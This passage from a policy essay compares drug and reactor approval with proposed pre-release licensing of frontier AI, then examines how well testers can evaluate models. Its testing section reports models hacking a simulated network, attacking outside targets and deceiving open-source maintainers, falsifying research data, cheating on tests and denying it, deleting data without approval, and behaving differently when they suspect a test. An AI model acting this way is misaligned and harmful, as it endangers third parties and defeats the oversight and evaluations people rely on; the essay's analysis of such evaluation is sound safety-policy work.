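Drugs have the longest record of approval before sale. After laboratory and animal tests, a company sends the FDA its plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to stop them. Phase 1 tests the drug's safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The company then applies to sell the drug, and the FDA keeps watching for side effects after approving it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because companies drop them after disappointing results.

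The FDA can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that would have helped. A typical trial allows a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug and about a 20% chance of missing a useful one (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*). A stricter test lets through fewer useless drugs but misses more useful ones, unless the company pays for a larger trial.

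### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until its withdrawal in November 1961, according to the medical history *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The drug left more than 10,000 children with missing or shortened limbs and other damage.

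Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States in the early 1960s. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, kept finding the evidence inadequate until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe.

Approval before sale worked, but the law barely regulated research, so the American company was able to send 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors. Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 20,000 patients took them, and that ten women who did so early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. A law that covered only the release of AI models would leave a similar gap for internal use.

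In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over human trials, which closed the gap. Congress also removed the time limit on the agency's decision and required companies to prove that a drug works, changes that had less to do with thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that the new law would still not have kept thalidomide off the market. The drug was an effective sedative, and rats and mice, the usual test animals, are much less sensitive to it than human embryos.

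### What the 1962 law cost

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient. From 1963 to 1970, the average fell to 16.1. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) blamed the 1962 law for the entire fall.

Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and the number of drugs already on it. He used it to estimate that without the law, companies would have kept introducing about 41 a year. But the model was based on only 15 years of data, and the annual count had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which Peltzman attributed to market conditions.

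Losing new drugs does no harm if they were useless. To test whether they were, Peltzman looked at whether doctors gave up on new drugs after four years of experience with them. Doctors mostly kept using them, both before and after 1962, so Peltzman concluded that few of the drugs had been useless and that the law had saved patients very little money. He estimated a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases, not counting any gain in safety.

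The calculation assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, and there is good evidence that they often can't. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the 1962 law made the agency re-examine more than 3,400 drugs it had approved for safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products not effective, according to the Wikipedia article *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*. Some of these may have worked without proof, and the count doesn't show how many patients took them. Still, if almost a third of the products failed, the waste was probably much larger than Peltzman thought.

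*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that if nobody checks the quality of trials, companies that run cheap, poor ones will outcompete companies that run good ones.

The FDA's own reply, at Senate hearings in 1973, was weaker. Officials said the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, but Peltzman later answered that their criteria for importance were highly subjective. The officials also refused to put a dollar value on a life, then asserted that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the risks without measuring either.

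A comparison with Britain supports Peltzman's view that the law slowed innovation. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but about half as many in 1966–71. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, reviewed the drugs individually and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the extra caution.

Some of the delay came from how the FDA ran its reviews. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block them. The agency then removed some bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told senators that it had "improved markedly".

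When a senator challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans couldn't get, one of the two examples was practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain. Doctors there soon found that it could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, sometimes fatally, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Slow approval of beta blockers probably led to many American deaths, but it also protected Americans from practolol.

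### Faster reviews and deadlines

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews were worth between $14 billion and $31 billion to patients and companies. It also estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster reviews and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

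That last figure may be far too low because of Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from reports sent to the FDA, but most side effects go unreported. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared the medical records of people taking Vioxx and similar drugs. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, Vioxx killed 39,000 to 62,000 people. At about 16 lost years per death, that is 630,000 to 1 million years of life lost, more than the faster reviews saved.

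However, the clearest evidence against Vioxx came from trials that reported results after its approval, so a slower review might also have approved it. The case shows how much damage one mistaken approval can do, but it doesn't show that deadlines caused the mistake.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested the effect of deadlines more directly. Among 337 drugs that the FDA approved under the new system, they compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The last-minute approvals had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that hurried reviewers skimp on the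 final stages, such as deciding what the label should warn about.

The FDA had found errors in an earlier version of this research. After corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the ratio considerably, and difficult drugs may be more likely to be approved near a deadline.

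The FDA can sometimes move fast without much loss of quality. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its covid vaccine on 20 November 2020 and got it 21 days later. Reviewers had good evidence to work with, because a trial of about 44,000 people had just shown that the vaccine worked. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year had "unprecedented net benefits".

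How strict the FDA should be depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the approval standard that would do patients the least harm for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases, counting harm both from approving useless drugs and from rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, the best standard would accept a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving a useless drug, about ten times the usual 2.5%, because a dying patient loses little by trying one. For prostate cancer, it would accept only 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is slightly too lax.

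These results depend on how the researchers value each mistake, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Unlike a dying patient who chooses to risk taking a new drug, strangers can't choose whether to face the risks of a frontier model. That is a reason to be stricter about catastrophic risks than about defects that affect only paying customers.

### Licensing a reactor

An American power company traditionally needed one permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and another to run it. The company could therefore spend billions on a plant and never use it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never went into commercial operation, after state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

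Since 1989 companies have been able to get a combined licence, which settles a reactor's design and site before construction starts. The company must then pass a list of inspections and tests showing that it built what the commission approved. The first new reactors completed this way were two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The company applied in 2008, got the licence in 2012 and started the units in 2023 and 2024, so licensing took four years and construction then took more than eleven. The units cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

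Getting a new design approved can itself be expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million developing its first design and preparing the application, and had more than two million pages of supporting documents ready for inspectors. The commission began reviewing the design in early 2017 and certified it in January 2023. In November 2023, NuScale and its first customer cancelled their project as the expected price of its power rose.

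### Why reactors became expensive

The cost of building American reactors rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blame safety rules, which multiplied in the 1970s and again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Some of the new rules applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

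In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more slowly in France, and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive over time. American rules could explain the difference, but so could South Korea's practice of repeatedly building the same few designs for a single utility.

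Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that the study had cherry-picked data and disguised the true cost of nuclear power. Alexander Gilbert and colleagues also criticized it. Much of the argument was about the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built overnight. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $6 billion, spent evenly over construction, and its owner borrows at 8% a year. With interest, the plant costs about $7.3 billion if it takes five years to build and about $9.9 billion if it takes 12.

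Lovering and colleagues defended overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, as a fairer way to compare countries and decades with different interest rates. That is reasonable for comparing engineering, but overnight costs probably understate the effect of regulation, because delay is one of the main ways that regulation can make a reactor more expensive.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that more than half of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The containment building, the shell meant to keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent plants also got far less done per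 hour than the industry had expected.

This makes it hard to blame regulation for everything, but it doesn't show exactly how much regulation contributes, because rules can also raise soft costs, for example when a crew has to wait for an inspector. Nobody has cleanly separated the cost of the rules from the cost of bad management.

### The coal burned instead

When a regulator delays a reactor, power companies usually burn more coal or gas, and the pollution kills people. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, in *Electricity generation and health* (2007), estimated the deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity in Europe. Coal caused 24.6 deaths, gas 2.8 and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so a one-year delay would cost:

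If coal replaces it: 7.9 × 24.6 ≈ 194 lives

If gas replaces it: 7.9 × 2.8 ≈ 22 lives

A forum of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl could eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Delaying 20 nuclear reactors by a year would kill nearly as many people if coal plants supplied the electricity instead. If gas plants supplied it, it would take a year's delay to about 180 reactors to kill as many.

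These figures probably overstate the harm a delay would cause in the United States today, because power plants there burn less coal and have better pollution controls. Strict regulation may also partly explain nuclear power's low death rate. Even so, a commission whose job was to prevent reactor accidents had little reason to count the deaths from coal. An AI regulator could similarly overlook the benefits of a model it delays.

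### Faster nuclear licensing since 2024

Congress tried to correct the imbalance with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the commission to change its mission statement so that regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy. It also cut by about half the commission's hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants. It set a 25-month target for final decisions on some reactors that use an approved design at an existing nuclear site.

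President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further, telling the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules by November 2026. It also asked the commission to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. The commission has to limit the fees it charges if a review runs late, so missing a deadline would cost it money. The FDA's user-fee system creates a similar pressure, and Carpenter and colleagues' results are a reason to watch for approvals rushed just before a deadline.

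Reviews have become faster. TerraPower applied in 2024 to build an advanced reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The commission finished its safety review in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, compared with the 27 months originally scheduled. It issued the construction permit in March 2026, but TerraPower still needs an operating licence. No reactor licensed on the faster timetable has produced commercial power yet, so there is no evidence on whether faster reviews have made reactors cheaper or less safe.

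### What carries over to AI

Approval before release is less reliable for AI than for drugs. The FDA can make a good decision about a drug because researchers can randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and count how many recover in each group. No one can run a trial like that for a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand models. Developers also keep updating their models after approval, while a drug stays the same.

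Approval before release is more valuable for AI than for reactors because models can be copied. Reactors stay where they were built, so if one turns out to have a faulty valve, the commission can order the owners of similar reactors to check theirs. A regulator can't reach every copy of a model once strangers have its weights, so the case for requiring approval first is strongest for open-weight models and for models whose theft would be dangerous.

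Approval could also increase risk if developers or their customers treated it as a guarantee and took fewer precautions themselves. Hatz describes a similar effect in research on technology races, where investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

The loss Peltzman measured came largely from drugs that companies never developed because testing them cost too much. This is unlikely to be a big problem for frontier AI at first, because a developer that spends billions on a model won't abandon it over a $20 million review. But NuScale's experience shows that compliance costs can grow far beyond $20 million.

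Opponents of approval have a better argument, which is that reviews may get longer. The 1938 law limited American drug reviews to 60 days, extendable to 180, but in 1991 they averaged 33 months. A 30-day AI review could grow in the same way as testers find more things to check and officials become more cautious after approving a model they should have stopped. If the review in the opening example took six months, it would cost $5 billion, and reviews would have to prevent one trillion-dollar disaster for every 200 models to break even. If it took 33 months, the model would be obsolete by the time it was released.

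A fixed deadline in the statute would prevent open-ended delays but encourage hasty decisions about the most complicated models. Letting the regulator extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, would be a sensible compromise. Hiring enough testers would help more, since the FDA got faster after 1992 partly because company fees paid for more reviewers.

The nuclear record also shows why a regulator should settle its requirements early. When regulators changed the rules for half-built reactors, companies had to redo expensive work and pay interest while they did it. An AI regulator could avoid much of this by publishing its safety criteria before a developer starts training, while keeping the test questions secret.

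## Can a regulator test a model well enough to judge it?

The previous section's case for a 30-day review assumed that the review would catch half of the models that would otherwise cause a disaster. Nobody knows whether a review could catch that many. Testers have become quite good at finding dangerous abilities but are much worse at showing that a model is safe, and an agency that approves models would need to do both.

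### What testers look for

A full test before release covers what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after its own staff, the British AI Security Institute and several outside groups had tested it in all three areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results.

Biology tests mostly consist of written questions, because it would be dangerous to have a model make a real pathogen. One test has 322 problems about virology experiments, each followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit for a problem only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 56%, while 36 virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI treats Astra as able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, but calls this a precaution, since a good written score doesn't show that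 a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory.

Hacking tests let the model act. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the British institute's hardest, Zero Energy, a simulated company network that institute staff secured as a real company would, with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards. The result therefore shows what someone who got past those safeguards could do with the model, not what an ordinary customer can do.

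Testers then examine the safeguards separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. Four private firms looked for a general way around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Their result is encouraging, but determined attackers have more time than hired testers. By December 2025, the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although safeguards were improving, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

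### The British test of Astra's conduct

Before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute also tested whether the model would attack outsiders without permission, as other models had done that summer (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not reach any real system. The testers turned off the filters that would normally block an attack to see what Astra would attempt.

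In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. In some of these, it invented identities to deceive the volunteers who maintain open-source software. After the testers changed the instructions to rule out internet use, it went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

A regulator would have trouble basing a decision on these results. A clear instruction reduced the attacks about thirtyfold, which suggests that a company could manage the problem. But 2 failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The institute found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI concluded from a broader set of tests that Astra was better behaved. Both may be right, since they tested different situations, and a regulator would have to decide which situations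 mattered.

The institute also had a "limited amount of testing time" for a related study of how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and could not complete the part in which the model works as an agent. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, but could run it at high volume and read its reasoning on only two of those days.

### Why a clean test proves so little

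Suppose testers give Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, 3,000 independent tasks and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that Heron fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

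Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million tasks without a failure. If each task took as long as the fastest Zero Energy run, the testing would cost $150 million and take almost two years, even with 1,000 copies of the model working at once. Short written questions are far cheaper, but a regulator would learn little from them about how a model behaves over hours of work.

A small test can easily miss a rare problem. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A tester who stopped after 500 runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsified data.

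OpenAI ran a much larger test by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. It flagged none for the most severe misbehaviour, which involves actions that form part of a wider harmful plan. By the same arithmetic, misbehaviour of the most severe kind could still occur up to 55 times in a million tasks. This estimate assumes the monitor caught every case, and OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

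These limits apply only if the test resembles real use. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and one who finds a prompt that works can use it thousands of times or publish it. A failure that occurs once in a billion random tests could then become common within a day.

### Tests that go out of date

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber test with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

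Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test is saturated and can't show which model is more dangerous. OpenAI has retired two of its hacking tests for this reason and may retire two of its biology tests. A regulator can still use a saturated test to establish that a model needs strong safeguards, but not whether the model has reached the next level of danger. Harder tests exist. Irregular, a security firm, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but none of the seven hardest.

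The institute keeps revising its estimate of how fast models' hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Two models that spring beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the 4.7-month rate, ability grows almost sixfold in a year, so a law that named a particular test would be out of date before most agencies could finish writing the rules to apply it.

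High scores can also be misleading. Astra got full marks on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model's training data probably included some of the software flaws. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute checked cheated on its hacking tests, and that most denied it when asked. Skilled testers have to read the records of individual runs to find out whether a model solved a problem or found a way around it.

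### Models that recognise a test

Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in actual use. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about Astra's conduct either way.

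Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether the people and systems in the institute's exercise were simulated, which they were. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that no real people are involved, the 60 attacks are less worrying than they look.

A regulator has good reason not to assume that it can test a model well enough to judge it. In July, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for this belief. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.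 A regulator should probably accept this advice, because otherwise it would have to excuse any model that said it thought the people it harmed were simulated.

More realistic tests help keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of them. But the previous model did so in only 2.8%, so testers will have to keep making their tests more realistic.

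### New tools and new versions

A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, which manages its memory, gives it tools and lets it try again. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, with software that OpenAI had built for the purpose. The test's maintainer measured 63%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. Customers can also build such software after release, so OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

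A model's test results also depend on how much computing power it is given. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits changed both the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A regulator that tests with a small budget will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

Developers also change their models and products so often that an agency that had to approve every change would never finish. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. About a month later, the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report for "dots", a new product made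 up of always-on agents that run on the same model.

### How long serious testing takes

| Work or legal limit | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest Zero Energy run | 5 hours 18 minutes |
| Astra's attack on a widely used browser, in OpenAI's laboratory | 41 hours |
| Apollo's tests of Astra's conduct | 3 days |
| Government access before release in Warner's Senate bill | 21 days |
| Review in Hassabis's proposal | Up to 30 days |
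| First emergency halt in the House FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days |
| British pause in the riskiest hacking tests | About 8 weeks |
| British investigation of Mythos 5's conduct | About 3 months |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months |

A well-prepared agency could run most existing tests within 21 or 30 days, but that is too little time to build a new test or investigate a strange result. Järviniemi and colleagues published their investigation three months after the incident, by which time OpenAI had released a newer model. An agency would therefore need permanent staff to build tests between releases, and a way to extend the review when it found something unexpected.

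A regulator would also need secure places to run the tests. After its July incident, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests to tighten its controls on internet access and start monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra during the pause, after the institute had tested it in simulation. If British law had required the full set of tests before release, the government would have had to delay the model or waive some requirements.

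### The people available to do it

CAISI has a small budget of about $15 million and has to follow federal pay rules, which hold most civil servants to just under $200,000 a year, perhaps a fifth of what a good AI engineer can earn. It would have more trouble hiring people who know what to look for than paying for computing. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, for one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra. At $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, which CAISI could afford.

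CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The first left in February 2025. The Trump administration later chose Colin Burns, then replaced him because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that Fall gave no reason, but that the centre was thought to have lost influence in a struggle within the administration over AI policy. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute that houses CAISI, took over as acting director. The centre appears to have a new name, since the British institute now refers to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

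Britain has built more capacity. According to an early progress report by the AI Security Institute, Britain's science department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By 2025 the institute advertised that it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding (roughly six times CAISI's budget) and technical salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000. Its technical leadership has also been steadier than CAISI's. Jade Leung joined in October 2023 and was still chief technology officer in December 2025, when she was also advising the prime minister.

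The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promote AI or work on other parts of the AI Act. The Commission set aside €46.5 million to establish the office. It has hired many specialists on temporary contracts, with starting pay from about €50,000 a year before allowances. In 2025 it offered outside contractors about €9 million to help evaluate the most serious risks. Using contractors is a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but they will often be the same few firms that the developers hire.

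Britain's progress suggests that a government can build a capable testing body in two or three years if it pays well and leaves the staff in place. None of these bodies has yet had to decide regularly, by a legal deadline, whether a company may release a model.

### An empty stamp?

If tests can't show that a model is safe, opponents of licensing can reasonably conclude that approval would mean little, because officials would either approve what the company submits or refuse it on a hunch. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour a standards body, want that body to admit openly that its early evaluations deserve only "provisional confidence". That would be honest, but a government seems unlikely to say the same on a licence.

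This argument is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to test at all, because a failed test can be very informative. OpenAI's hacking tests put Astra in the company's most dangerous category, so OpenAI restricted its own staff's use of the model and strengthened its safeguards before release. A regulator could use results like these to refuse permission or attach conditions, even if it could never certify that a model was safe.

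Others conclude the opposite, that weak tests are a reason to make the developer prove that its model is safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can check. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that models pass tests before release, that the tests continue afterwards, and that the government check companies' safety practices until a market of private assessors exists.

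Moving the burden of proof to the developer doesn't produce better evidence, however. The developer's tests have the same statistical limits as the regulator's, and if the law demanded proof that a catastrophe won't happen, no model could pass. The burden of proof mainly determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. To make such a rule workable, a legislature would have to specify things that a careful company can demonstrate.

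### Certifying the company instead of the model

Nguyen and colleagues propose process certification, under which examiners might check who ran Heron's safety tests, whether those people could stop a release, how the company protected the weights and what happened after each incident. The certificate would remain valid after an update to Heron if the company had followed the approved process.

Examiners could measure some of this much better than they can measure catastrophic risk. If they planted 300 known violations among Heron's ordinary tasks and the company's monitoring caught them all, the examiners could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of violations like these. They could also hold an unannounced drill and time how long staff took to shut the model down. Real violations may be subtler than planted ones, so the examiners would have to keep inventing new violations to plant.

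Process checks would also cover the period before release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now appearing earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The July incident is an example. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet, which the institute considers a possible cause. An examiner could have found this omission by reading the agents' instructions.

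A company could still follow every approved procedure and build a dangerous model. Examiners who certify processes can also end up checking that a document exists rather than whether it is any good. Monitoring often works only after the model has started doing harm. OpenAI concedes that its own system may miss bad behaviour or act too late, and the system doesn't cover every way that customers can use Astra.

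Better evidence could settle some of these questions. The argument that approval is meaningless would be stronger if separate teams testing the same model regularly reached different verdicts, if retests a few months later often reversed them, or if an agency approved every model it saw. It would be weaker if models that did badly in tests later caused more real incidents than models that did well. The case for certifying processes would be stronger if investigators traced most incidents to lapses an examiner could have spotted, and if companies that did well in drills had fewer incidents. It would be weaker if serious incidents kept happening at companies that had followed their procedures. Collecting this evidence would require testers to publish their predictions before a release and companies to report incidents in a common format.

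A regulator would need to test open-weight models themselves, because the developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers. One possible protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The institute found in October that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training could undo it. A regulator would therefore have to try retraining an open model for harmful purposes and then test the result.

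## Can a regulator stay independent of companies and politicians?

When an examiner finds a weakness at an AI company, the examiner has to report it and somebody has to act on the report. The company usually wants a milder report, while a president might want a harsher one if the company has been causing trouble. Older regulators have given in to both kinds of pressure, though much more in some industries than in others.

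### How industries capture regulators

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a rule lets ten companies overcharge 100 million customers by a dollar each, the companies gain an average of $10 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer has little reason to fight over a dollar. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

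The airlines in that example profited from strict rules that kept rivals out, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere accuses the big AI labs of wanting the same. People who worry about catastrophes mostly fear the opposite, a regulator that goes easy on the companies. Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, and David Moss of Harvard Business School call this "corrosive" capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection of studies they edited.

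Carpenter and Moss think scholars have been too quick to call it capture whenever an industry likes a rule. They ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended and caused the change. By that standard, capture is usually partial. An agency may favour the industry in some decisions and still leave the public better off than having no agency would, so repairing it often makes more sense than abolishing it. The book's remedies include paying someone to represent consumers, bringing in experts from outside the industry, and making officials justify their decisions to a court or another reviewer.

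One chapter, by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, argues that capture is hard to avoid when hardly anyone outside an industry understands its subject, because officials then have to rely on the industry's own experts. Frontier AI fits this description, so its regulator would face the same risk.

### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

It also describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. The FAA has to approve every new airliner but has too few engineers to check all the work, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these people itself, and they reported to it. From 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage them. The system grew to include about 1,500 Boeing employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

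The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to play down anything new. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that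 pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

FAA managers also gave way to Boeing. They overruled their own specialists on how much protection the MAX's rudder cables needed from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

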